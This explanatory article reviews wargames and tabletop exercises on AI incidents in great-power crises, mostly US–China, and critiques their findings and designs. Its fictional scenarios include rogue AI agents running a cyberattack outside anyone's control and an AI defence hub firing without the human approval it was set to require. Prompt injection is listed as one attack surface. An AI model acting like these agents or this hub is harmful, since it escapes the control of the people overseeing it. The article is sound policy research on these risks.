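# Tabletop exercises on AI incidents in great-power crises

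## What are these exercises, and who has run them?

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants, usually playing senior officials, respond to a fictional crisis as it unfolds. Over the past six years, think tanks, universities and a few governments have built such exercises around artificial intelligence. In these scenarios, an AI system malfunctions, gives bad advice or gets out of control, often when two nuclear-armed states are already close to fighting, and the players must decide what their government should do. The two states are nearly always the United States and China. Russia rarely appears in what organisers have published.

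Strategists use games to study nuclear war because, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out, they have no nuclear wars between states to observe. The same is true, for now, of great-power crises set off by an AI system. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) give another reason for games in *Infinite Potential*, a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI) for RAND, an American research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon. AGI is roughly an AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, though researchers dispute the definition. Smith and colleagues doubt that Washington will settle its AGI policy in advance. They expect it to make policy under the pressure of particular crises, and would like officials to have thought about such a crisis before one arrives.

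### Three formats

The guided tabletop is the lightest format. One group in one room plays one government, a facilitator leads the discussion, and the rival power appears only in the briefing. Because nobody plays China, the players face only Chinese moves that the designers wrote beforehand. The exercise produces a record of what people argued about, wanted to know and recommended. Some versions are smaller still. In HAIWIRE, an open-source exercise that *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes, participants draw a random AI incident, then a series of random "injects" (fresh complications), and respond to each one. A small group can finish in about twenty minutes.

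In a two-sided wargame, a second team plays the rival, and rules determine what happens when the teams' choices conflict. Unlike a guided tabletop, this gives players an opponent who can see where they are weak and attack there. In *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, an American and a Chinese side each had a limited stock of tokens to spread over ten "attack surfaces". Five were ordinary infrastructure, such as ports and freight rail. The other five belonged to the AI layer that increasingly runs such infrastructure, and included sensor manipulation and prompt injection (slipping hostile instructions into text that an AI system reads). A side won a surface by having three more tokens there than its opponent. After the Americans set up their defences, the attackers responded by concentrating on the West Coast ports.

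Wargames can also have more than two sides. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures in which players play the United States, China and AI companies.

An experimental wargame works like a clinical trial. Many teams play the same scenario separately, but the designers vary some feature of it (the treatment) and randomly assign each team a version. If the groups' decisions then differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the likely cause. In the main example, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University and its Hoover Institution put 48 teams through a crisis near Taiwan. They told some teams that a new AI-enabled weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less so, and they varied the training of its crew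 in the same way. Whatever a team advises, the president then switches the weapon on and it misfires. This gives the players less influence over events, but their answers are comparable because every team faces the same accident.

### One session, start to finish

The RAND sessions that Smith and colleagues describe are guided two-hour tabletops that require no preparation from the players. Ten to 16 players, chosen for their careers and expertise, act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Each player represents the interests of one office but need not imitate anyone who has held it. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology are much as they are now unless the briefing says otherwise.

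In the first turn, a subject-matter expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and the players ask questions. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, the crisis begins with a vast cyberattack that nobody can yet trace. The facilitator then leads a discussion of the group's objectives, the courses of action that its fictional staff has prepared, and the possible consequences of each. The group then recommends a course of action to the president.

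The game then jumps ahead, by a week in this scenario, and the expert returns to report that AI agents under nobody's control carried out the attack. The group advises the president again. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to look back at their first-turn choices given what they now know. Some groups also "backcast", or work out what somebody could have done before the crisis to prevent or soften it. Notetakers record the discussion. RAND's analysts compare the notes from several runs (a run is one group playing the game once) and publish an after-action report. It covers the questions the players' judgements depended on, the capabilities they wished for, and the plans, or "playbooks", they thought someone should already have written.

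The second turn usually does more than raise the stakes, and a good one removes whatever the players relied on in the first. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the same format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, who played cabinet members. Their crisis began with criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional model backed by the players' own government, for cyberattacks. The government had some leverage over the company because it funded it. In the second turn, the government lost that leverage when a competing model appeared with equal abilities, few safeguards and open weights, meaning that anyone could download and run it.

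The designers write both turns in advance, so players get the same bad news in the second turn whatever they chose in the first, even if they handled it well.

### What goes wrong in the scenario

An AI incident is harm or a near miss caused by an AI system doing something its operators did not intend. Exercise designers stage these incidents in four main ways.

The simplest incident in these exercises is a weapon that misfires. The Hoover game has an American version and one in which the players advise the Chinese president. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes taking part in the Chinese version in Washington in the autumn of 2025. The system at fault in that game was an AI hub that coordinated a Chinese naval force's defences and opened fire on an American ship.

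Faulty advice or a false warning is harder for outsiders to detect, because people still make the decision and give the order. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official whom Keating interviewed, worries that an enemy could feed false data to the AI systems that assess threats, causing leaders to make quick decisions based on bad intelligence.

The third kind involves rogue AI, meaning software agents that act outside the control of any person or state, as in Robot Insurgency. Unlike a weapon that misfires, a rogue agent has no government owner that can apologise or pay compensation. Until someone works out that no government owns it, the players may suspect each other's governments.

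The last is an AI-designed pathogen that escapes by accident. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) use it in the Viral Uplift scenario of *Infinite Potential*, a title RAND gives every report in the series. The virus causes a pandemic while several states and non-state groups race to acquire similar weapons.

*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exercise, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, ran with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. An extremist group in a fictional country poses as a biotechnology startup, engineers a virus with AI design tools and releases it on purpose. Over three moves the outbreak grows from about 55,000 cases to more than 850 million, with 60 million deaths. As with the criminals using FlowGPT, the AI tools do what their users want, and no great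 power is accused. Strictly speaking, both exercises are about misuse, and they leave out the suspicion that the other government caused the incident, which makes the US–China games so tense.

In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players responded first to a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then to an American company that claimed to have already reached AGI and wanted government support. This scenario has no accident either, but it is relevant because it deals with the rivalry in which an AI incident would take place.

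### Three ways a crisis gets worse

Strategists classify escalation by what the people involved intended. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) defines two of the three kinds that come up in these games.

Escalation is accidental when it follows from an event that nobody intended, as when an American ship's AI weapon kills Chinese sailors by mistake and Beijing retaliates. It is inadvertent when one side acts on purpose but does not realise how threatening the act will look. In the script of the Hoover game, the United States sends a carrier group towards Taiwan and calls its patrols routine, while a Chinese spokesperson warns that Washington is "playing with fire". Escalation is deliberate in Red Kraken, where Beijing attacks American ports to slow the US deployment while it moves against Taiwan.

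These categories are harder to separate in a crisis. The side that owns a weapon may regard a misfire as an accident, while the other side sees only dead sailors and may conclude that somebody gave an order. If the second side then fires back as a limited warning, and the first takes the warning for the start of a war, the same incident will have involved all three categories within hours.

Keating borrows the "flash war" thesis from Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official. It is the idea that the automated systems of two militaries could escalate a crisis by reacting to each other's moves faster than people could step in. The thesis is modelled on the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs responding to one another helped to knock nearly 9 per cent off the Dow Jones index within minutes. The index regained most of that loss in less than an hour, but ships lost in a flash war could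 not be recovered.

### Where the method came from, and who uses it now

RAND was already running political-military games in the 1950s. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2021 study of that period by J. R. Emery, which found that early attempts to replace human players with computer models produced more "rational" play but also more use of nuclear weapons. RAND later developed a format called "The Day After . . .", first for studies of nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how its staff then adapted the format to computer attacks. Between January and June 1995, they ran a scenario about a conflict between Iran and the United States over a threat to Saudi Arabia six times, revising it as they went. The AGI exercises are the latest use of the format. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about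 13 players per two-hour session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now speaks of "hundreds" of simulations. The reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift cover 20 runs in total, so they leave out most of the exercises.

Governments have mostly been partners in these exercises. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped RAND Europe and the Canadian research institute Mila develop the European sessions. In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted a full-day exercise jointly with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* grew out of that exercise.

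The exercises differ considerably in size, and only some include a rival power in the scenario.

| Exercise and organiser | Account by | Dates | Rivals in the scenario | Type of incident | Runs and players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Four years from September 2020 | United States, China, AI companies | Race to advanced AI | 43 games |
| US–China crisis game, Hoover Institution and Stanford | Lamparth and colleagues | Published 2024 | United States, China | AI weapon misfires | 48 teams, 214 players |
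| NTI and Munich Security Conference | Severance and colleagues | February 2025 | None; extremist group | Deliberate release of an AI-designed virus | 1 run, 14 players |
| Robot Insurgency, RAND | Smith and colleagues | Two months from spring 2025 | United States; China among the suspects | Rogue AI agents | 4 runs, 50 players |
| US–China crisis game played from the Chinese side, Hoover Institution | Keating | Autumn 2025 | China, United States | AI defence system misfires | Several groups of Washington staffers and China specialists |
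| Two Moonshots, RAND | Predd and colleagues | Published October 2025 | United States, China | No accident; race to AGI | 6 runs |
| Viral Uplift, RAND | Shenk and colleagues | Published April 2026 | United States; several states and non-state groups | Accidental release of an AI-generated virus | 10 runs, 119 players |
| European sessions, RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute and Mila | Shamir and colleagues | Published July 2026 | None; criminals | Misuse of AI models for cyberattacks | 3 runs, 15–20 players each |

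## What did players do after an AI weapon fired by mistake?

The best evidence comes from the Hoover and Stanford crisis game, in which an American AI weapon kills Chinese militiamen near Taiwan. The teams' choices varied with China's behaviour after the deaths, but not detectably with the accuracy of the weapon or the training of its crew. This is the main result for human players in the paper by Lamparth and colleagues, and it should be interpreted cautiously because every team had the same accident. The paper covers 214 experts in 48 teams, while an earlier version covers 107 in 21.

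### A carrier group among militia boats

The game takes place in 2026. Chinese bombers fly into Taiwan's air defence identification zone, the airspace in which Taiwan expects aircraft to identify themselves. The United States promises Taiwan new missiles and artillery, which would require up to 1,000 American advisers and trainers on the island. China then holds a large exercise that resembles an invasion. The United States sends a carrier strike group led by the USS Ronald Reagan, and China sends warships, coast guard vessels and maritime militia to follow it. The militia uses civilian boats, many of them fishing boats, whose crews work under state direction.

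The boats manoeuvre dangerously close to the American ships. When a US destroyer with a mechanical fault tries to return to port, the boats crowd it even more. A helicopter flies extra security personnel out to the destroyer, and militiamen shoot at it with light weapons. Nobody is hurt, and the American commander decides not to fire back. But the ships' crews have too much to do, and their existing defences react too slowly to so many boats and aircraft.

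The players now take over, acting as deputies, one level below the cabinet officials of the RAND games. The Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*, a set of briefing slides from August 2023, lists six roles, including the deputy secretaries of state and defence and the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific. Teams averaged between four and five people, so many cannot have had a separate player for each role. The players plan for one week and can count only on American forces already in the region, though they may also recommend diplomacy, sanctions and other measures.

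The commander of the carrier group wants permission to switch on an AI defence system. It links the defences of all the ships in the group, tells friend from foe and ranks targets by importance. The system has passed its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. It can fire on its own or wait for a person to approve each shot. Letting it fire without approval makes the group 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat because it fires faster.

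Only the president can authorise the system, and he has given the deputies three priorities, in this order: protect the lives of American service members, minimise damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis with China. The first two favour a faster defence. The main reason to worry about shooting at the wrong boat is the risk of escalation, which ranks last. A team that insists on human approval also gives up the extra combat effectiveness. The briefing therefore gives players more reason to choose automation, although they read in the slides that there is no correct solution.

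In move one, the designers randomly varied two facts about the weapon. Some teams read that it had assessed threats correctly 95 to 99 per cent of the time in tests, and others read that the figure was 70 to 85 per cent. Some read that the crew was well trained and that the system had been evaluated in high-stress conditions much like those in the crisis. The rest read that the crew had received basic computer-based training and that only some members had hands-on experience.

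By move two, the American ships have been through hundreds of incidents in three days. If the system had judged 200 of them, it would have misjudged 2 to 10 at the higher accuracy figure and 30 to 60 at the lower one. Some of those errors would be missed threats, which would not lead the system to kill a fisherman. Still, even the more accurate version would probably misjudge several situations within days, so the accident that follows is plausible.

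In move two, the president has switched the weapon on, regardless of what the team advised. A destroyer connected to the AI system opens fire on militia boats and causes heavy Chinese casualties. Chinese social media users hail the dead as heroes and call on their government to punish the United States. America's allies stay silent, waiting to see what Washington does. The designers tell every team that the weapon did not perform as intended, so the players know it was an accident, but they cannot know whether Beijing believes that.

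The designers then randomly assign each team one of two versions of China's behavior. In the "revisionist" version, American intelligence reports a secret speech in which Xi Jinping says the time is ripe to take Taiwan. Beijing declares the seas around the island internal Chinese waters, starts to regulate all flights in and out, and warns that it will do whatever is necessary to enforce this. In the "status quo" version, Beijing condemns the shooting and announces live-fire exercises, but it also calls for calm and deploys no new forces. The text of this version is a little muddled, since Chinese vessels still operate close to the carrier group even though the militia and coast guard have withdrawn from it.

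### What changed the teams' choices

Lamparth and colleagues found that China's posture affected players' responses, but they detected no effect from crew training or the weapon's accuracy. In the earlier sample of 21 teams, they saw a tendency for accuracy to matter, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Even 48 teams is a small sample for ruling out a moderate effect.

Accuracy mattered surprisingly little. A system that is wrong about three threats in ten is far more dangerous to switch on near a crowd of fishing boats than one that is wrong about one in a hundred. Perhaps experienced officials do not trust test scores for a weapon that has never been used in a crisis. Or perhaps most teams wanted a person to approve each shot whatever the score, so a better score would have made little difference to their decisions. The published results are not enough to distinguish between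 these explanations, though the Chinese version of the game, discussed below, lends some support to the second.

The effect of China's posture is easier to understand. A government that has accidentally killed foreign sailors has to judge how the sailors' government will respond, and the teams had very different answers in the two versions. On this evidence, an AI accident need not lead to a wider conflict by itself, and much may depend on how the victims' government behaves in the following days.

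But the game did not give the two kinds of information equal prominence. Accuracy was a single line about test results, which players read before the accident. China's posture was a whole set of news reports about troop movements, territorial claims and secret speeches, which players read immediately before their second decision, so some effect was to be expected. The intelligence was also unusually clear, because real officials seldom receive a plain report of what the rival leader privately intends. The summary table of results lists only "effect" for posture, without a size or direction, so it does not show whether the revisionist China drew the tougher response.

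The paper gives little detail about what the human teams did. Its charts show how often teams made each choice, but its text mainly describes how they differed from the language models that played the same game. In the 21-team version, for example, people were less inclined than GPT-3.5 to let the weapon fire on its own. The Hoover Institution told players that it would publish the results in an academic journal or another public outlet. So far, the main public account appears to be this paper, which is about language models and uses the human teams as a basis for comparison.

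The statistics also don't show whether players switched the weapon off, which may be the most obvious question about what they did. The figures come from boxes that teams ticked on a form. In move two, the boxes covered military action, a draft, diplomacy, economic punishment, cyber operations and several other responses. There was no box for switching the weapon off, apologising, paying compensation or investigating the accident with China, though a team could write any of these into its overall plan.

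### What counts as aggressive

Lamparth and colleagues also checked whether teams behaved consistently between moves. Teams that were aggressive in move one had a 0.94 probability of being aggressive again in move two. For teams that were de-escalatory in move one, the probability was 0.65.

The 95 per cent intervals for these estimates are 0.86 to 1.00 for the first group and 0.50 to 0.78 for the second. The researchers calculated them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the real teams, repeating the calculation on each, and measuring how much the results vary. The intervals do not overlap, so the gap between the groups is probably not due to chance. How to interpret the gap depends on which choices count as aggressive.

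| Move | Aggressive | De-escalatory |
|---|---|---|
| One: orders for the carrier group | Fire at Chinese vessels close to the group; AI picks the target and fires; AI picks the target and a person fires; a person picks the target and fires | Hold fire unless fired upon; hold fire without the president's approval; hold fire at all costs |
| Two: response to the crisis | Military action, whether to deter, defend or attack; activating reserves or a draft; raising defence production; economic punishment; special operations; information operations; foreign intelligence; domestic intelligence; cyber operations | Diplomacy; economic incentives |

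Some of these labels are strange. In move one, a team counts as aggressive if it keeps every targeting and firing decision in human hands, which is the most cautious way to run the ships' defences. In move two, gathering intelligence about China counts as aggressive, just as invading does. Lamparth and colleagues call the classification subjective. They use it only to compare human players with language models, whose choices are labelled the same way, and did not intend it to measure how warlike the human teams were.

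The labels also make a high aggressiveness score in move two almost unavoidable. The paper calculates this score by subtracting the de-escalatory choices from the aggressive ones, and only two boxes count as de-escalatory. A team that ticks five or more boxes must therefore score as aggressive, even if it ticks both of those. If the probabilities of 0.94 and 0.65 rest on a similar calculation, a team would look aggressive simply because it took many actions.

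The menu of options changed between the two moves, and nearly everything on the second menu counted as aggressive. The figure of 0.65 is therefore not evidence that the accident pushed cautious teams into aggression, even though these teams had held back before the shooting and most of them were "aggressive" after it.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.65 is more informative. Both groups filled in the same second form, so the lopsided menu does not explain it. It probably reflects lasting differences in temperament between teams. But nobody assigned teams to be hawkish in move one, so the gap does not show that their first choices caused their second ones. A team with several hawks would probably have made aggressive choices in both moves anyway.

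### The missing comparison groups

The Hoover game cannot show whether AI accidents are dangerous because the weapon fired on the militia in all 48 runs, leaving no teams without an accident for comparison. If teams took a hard line in move two, they may have been responding to the militiamen's deaths or, equally, to China's harassment of a damaged American destroyer, which had gone on for days and would call for a response even if nobody had died.

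There was also no comparison group in which a person made the same mistake. If a frightened gunner on the destroyer had killed the same number of militiamen, players might have responded in the same way. That would suggest they were reacting mainly to the deaths rather than to the AI's role.

An experiment that could settle this would need at least three groups in the same crisis: one where nobody shoots, one where a sailor fires by mistake, and one where the AI does. Comparing the first two groups' choices would measure the effect of an accidental killing, and comparing the last two would measure the added effect of the AI being the one that fired. The Hoover game has only the third group, so it can't measure either effect.

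The omission matters because there are plausible arguments in both directions, and nothing in the 48 runs helps to decide between them. An AI misfire could be easier to forgive than a human one, since no officer chose to kill anyone and a government can blame a faulty machine without disgracing its own sailors. It could also be harder to forgive. The rival may suspect that "the computer did it" is a cover story, or may conclude that switching on an untried weapon next to fishing boats was reckless enough to count as a choice to kill. The weapon's owner, meanwhile, may be quicker to pull its ships back because it fears the same fault will cause another shooting.

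The lack of groups without the accident was not a design mistake. The game varied accuracy, training and China's posture, and it can provide some evidence about the effects of those three. Two levels of each already made eight versions of the game, with about six teams for each. Adding groups without the accident would have required more teams or fewer variations.

### The same crisis from Beijing's side

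The fullest description of the Chinese version of the game is Keating's account of his own session in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, which he wrote for Vox in June 2026. He and his teammates played vice chairs of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. They had to advise Xi Jinping on whether to let a naval commander switch on the AI hub.

The situation mirrored the American version. An American carrier was approaching, Chinese militiamen had already fired on an American helicopter, and the commander could no longer keep track of all the ships and aircraft. The hub had never seen combat and had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. After a tense discussion, Keating's group recommended using the hub on condition that it wait for a final order before firing.

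Every other group in the session also chose to keep a human in the loop, and kept to that choice however dangerous the crisis became, even though the briefing had described the system as reliable. This is the clearest description available of what players in the Hoover games wanted from the weapon. They were willing to use it, but not to let it fire by itself. Their choice also fits the finding that accuracy had no detectable effect on the American teams. If no group removes the human when the system scores 95 per cent, a score of 80 per cent can do little to make groups more careful, unless it leads them to leave the system off altogether.

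One session is weak evidence for that. Keating had agreed not to name or quote the other players, so his readers cannot tell how close any of the decisions were. The players were also Americans imagining what Chinese generals would do, and they may have been less willing to trust a machine than the generals would be.

A few days later in the game, the hub malfunctioned anyway and killed some of the people aboard an American vessel. American politicians and commentators demanded retaliation. US ships began joint patrols with the Taiwanese navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that Donald Trump was close to declaring a formal alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there.

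The one safeguard every group had chosen was to keep the right to give the final order, but in the script the weapon fired without that order. A real system could fail in this way, since an approval setting is also software. Hersman, the former Pentagon official, believes meaningful human control requires at least that a system never exceed the authority its users have given it, a condition the fictional hub did not meet.

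But the malfunction happens whatever the players decide, so the game cannot show whether human approval makes accidents less likely, and it is not evidence that a human in the loop is useless. To test this, the designers would have to let the choice of setting change the chance of an accident, and then some groups would avoid the misfire.

A person who gives approval may be relying on bad information, a weakness of human approval that the script does not test. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, relays CNN's account of a real case from spring 2026, in which an AI-written intelligence report led American forces to prepare to intercept a Chinese ship.

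Neither version of the game includes players from the side that suffers the accident. The players are American when an American weapon kills Chinese militiamen, and Chinese when a Chinese weapon kills Americans. The government whose weapon fired has the best reasons to regard the shooting as a mistake and to want the crisis to end.

The other government has the harder decision because it has to judge whether the shooting was a mistake. In both versions, the designers wrote its reaction in advance, so no player controlled China's posture. That posture was the only one of the three variations that had a detectable effect on the American teams.

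### A Taiwan crisis without the misfire

George Mason University adapted the same scenario to compare human officials with a language model. In December 2023, its National Security Institute and Mercatus Center assembled a committee of nine people, several of them former senior officials, and had GPT-4 play an identical committee. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024), the published account, describes no AI weapon or misfire, but it shows how one group of Americans behaved in much the same crisis without the accident.

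The game had three turns of about 40 minutes each. A separate group played China and responded to each committee independently. The Hoover players had no opponent who reacted to what they did.

The human committee took a hard line from the start. Chinese vessels had surrounded a disabled American destroyer, and the committee ordered the carrier group to reach it, using lethal force if nothing else worked. In the second turn, China demanded that the Americans leave and moved to block trade routes to Tokyo and Manila. The committee refused to leave and threatened to put merchant ships under the American flag and escort them through the strait. The idea came from the "tanker war" of the 1980s, when the US Navy protected shipping in the Persian Gulf. The committee also ordered a covert cyber operation against Chinese forces that were jamming communications.

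In the third turn, China stopped exporting electronics to the United States, an unattributed laser attack disabled an American satellite, and Chinese troops gathered near Kinmen and Matsu, two small island groups that Taiwan governs close to the Chinese coast. The committee responded with sweeping sanctions and warned that it would regard any attack on an American satellite as an act of war. It promised to defend the main island of Taiwan but did not authorise force to protect Kinmen and Matsu, which the members judged indefensible.

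GPT-4's committee was more cautious than the human players for most of the game. It told the carrier group to act defensively, relied on high-level diplomacy and limited its sanctions to Chinese military commanders. It became more willing to fight than the humans only in the last turn, when it recommended preparing a rapid military response in case China moved against the islands.

In the game against the human committee, the China team pulled its forces back from the islands and reopened contact between the two defence ministries. In the game against GPT-4, it seized the islands and kept up its blockade to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan. The China team explained in the debriefing that the humans had seemed more willing to use force than GPT-4.

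The George Mason humans would rank as highly aggressive under the Hoover scoring, yet their crisis was the one that calmed down, which complicates the idea that aggressive choices make a crisis worse. The scoring also doesn't distinguish between different uses of diplomacy. Hoover teams received credit for de-escalation whenever they ticked the "diplomacy" box, but the human committee at George Mason used diplomacy mainly to issue threats and draw red lines. A team that ticked the box to apologise after a misfire would get the same score as one that ticked it to deliver an ultimatum.

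The human committee was confrontational even though no AI had killed anyone. So if the Hoover teams were tough after their misfire, the misfire may not be the reason. The Hoover experiment needed a control group to test this, and the committee's single game cannot serve as one because it had a different script and a live opponent.

The George Mason game is weak evidence that toughness makes Beijing back down. It was played only once. The China team were American staff of the National Security Institute, and Jaffer and Jones acknowledge that these players may have judged the crisis as Americans would. Jaffer and Jones also acknowledge that the team was not fully separate from the human committee's discussions, so it may have heard how determined the members sounded as well as what they decided. Jaffer, who chaired that committee, also founded and directs the institute, so the players who backed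 down worked for him.

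## Do automated forces and AI advisers make players escalate?

The Hoover players had only one AI weapon to worry about, their own side's. Other designers have put AI throughout the forces or staffs of both rivals. In the most violent of these games, misunderstandings over uncrewed ships and aircraft ended in a missile attack on an American and Japanese fleet. In a more controlled study, players retaliated more forcefully when they knew little about the rival's AI, but only in the last of three rounds. AI advisers tended to slow people down by giving them more to check.

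### A blockade by one destroyer

RAND's wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) set the United States, Japan and South Korea against China in a future East Asia where all four had many autonomous systems. Some were vehicles, such as uncrewed aircraft that hunt submarines, and others were software, including Laoshi, a central AI system that helped China's commanders make decisions. Players could choose how much freedom to give their machines, up to full autonomy.

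The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan published an account of the moves in December 2020. China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, but this had little effect because the carrier was not modern enough. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. They set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy, and China only watched.

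China next tried a very limited blockade of Japan, and its AI sent a single destroyer to close one port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship was lost. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

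Nobody had died so far. The allies then decided that China had gone too far and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleet near the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties. The allies pulled their ships out of range, and China declared victory. The game ended there, although the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

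Much of this was inadvertent escalation. China deliberately sank an uncrewed ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft, but it may have thought this carried little risk. The allies responded by killing a crew. The lone destroyer caused confusion for a different reason. When a human admiral sends one ship to a port, the other side can reasonably ask what message he is sending, but the Americans had no way to know whether the AI's order was meant to send one.

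RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but the sequence of moves gives this only limited support. Speed may have mattered in the fighting within a move, but no turning point in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation account depends on a machine reacting before a person could step in. The allies, for example, sank the submarine because they had lost patience.

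RAND's other main argument is that the risk of escalation depends on whether people or machines make the decisions on each side, and which of them are physically at risk. Escalation is least likely when people decide and machines fight, because people can stop to think and losing a machine creates less pressure for revenge. The most dangerous arrangement is when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. In the game, the allies were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second.

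This argument is sensible, but a single game can do little to confirm it, and in this one the side that relied on human decisions was the first to kill anyone. The allies' caution also let China keep the initiative and largely determine when the conflict got worse. A government that expected this would be tempted to hand more decisions to machines, even if it accepted RAND's account of the risks.

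The players also used the autonomy settings as signals. They put missile defences on full automatic to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window. Such a signal works only if the other side can see it, and Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at reading such signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate, and suggests that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

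### Losing a drone and losing a crew

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, has directly tested one part of RAND's argument, the claim that losing a machine provokes less retaliation than losing people. Two real incidents suggest the claim is right. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But the incidents also differed in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the crew.

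Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, ran seven games with 28 people who had military experience. They played American military planners in teams of three to five, and had 30 minutes to prepare a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance plane over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone. The other three read an otherwise identical scenario in which it was a crewed MC-12 and all four people aboard had died.

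Lin-Greenberg expected more restraint after a drone loss for both practical and emotional reasons. Losing a drone gives planners less reason to destroy the enemy's air defences or protect their country's reputation for toughness. People are also less angry about a wrecked machine and less inclined to take risks for revenge. He had notetakers record the discussions so that he could look for both kinds of reasoning.

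According to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's report on a talk Lin-Greenberg gave there, no team that lost a drone proposed retaliatory strikes, and every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate. Seven games is a very small sample, but chance alone would rarely produce such a clean split. If three of the seven teams would have retaliated whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg's survey experiments with military officers also supported the result.

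The Hoover game lacked this kind of comparison, but the comparison does not test AI. People fly Predators by remote control, so the games measure the effect of removing the crew while humans still make the decisions. They also cover only a single shootdown. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could bring a harsher response, particularly if the losses began to weaken a country's forces. That may have happened in the RAND game, where the allies struck back after an incident involving a cargo ship, several moves of blockade and the loss of their submarine-hunting aircraft.

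In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drones make confrontations more frequent, because leaders will send a drone where they would not risk a pilot, but make each confrontation less likely to grow into a larger conflict. Whether the total danger rises or falls depends on how large the two effects are. The shootdown games measure only the second effect, because each game begins after someone has decided to send the aircraft.

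### Not knowing what the rival's AI can do

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2024) comes closer to testing AI itself. Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias ran two tabletop exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players acted for Green, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. Green and Purple could each still retaliate after a nuclear first strike. The designers invented the countries to keep players' opinions about China from affecting their answers, and they fixed Purple's moves in advance without telling the players.

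The designers randomly split the players into two groups and put them in separate rooms. They told one group about Purple's AI capabilities. The other group knew that Purple had AI but not how deeply its government and military relied on it. The crisis was otherwise identical.

In round one, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The designers graded each option from 1 to 6 by how escalatory it was. In round two, Purple fired cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, killing up to 20 of Orange's personnel and four of Green's advisers. In round three, Purple struck Green's own satellites, early-warning radars, bomber airfields and submarine ports, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

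In the last two rounds, players chose a military response, picked which part of Purple's "battle network" to hit, and rated the risk that their response would lead to nuclear escalation. A battle network is the chain from sensors through data processing, communications and decision-making to weapons.

| What CSIS compared | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
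| Round 1: types of response | Mix of diplomacy, information, military and economic measures | Similar mix | No |
| Round 1: strength of response | 10 choices at level 1, 14 at level 3 | 4 choices at level 1, 23 at level 3 | No, on average |
| Rounds 2 and 3: target in the battle network | Preference for disrupting decisions | Preference for hitting weapons | No |
| Round 2: nuclear risk | Expected limited conventional retaliation | Same | No |
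| Round 3: nuclear risk | Expected conventional strikes on nuclear forces | Same | No |
| Round 3: military response | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional attack | Yes |

Only the last row shows a significant difference. Players who did not know what Purple's AI could do tried to compensate by arguing for "escalating to de-escalate", meaning that a hard blow now might stop the war from growing. The other group held back, partly to leave Purple a way out, and talked about sending signals to Purple's algorithms as well as its leaders.

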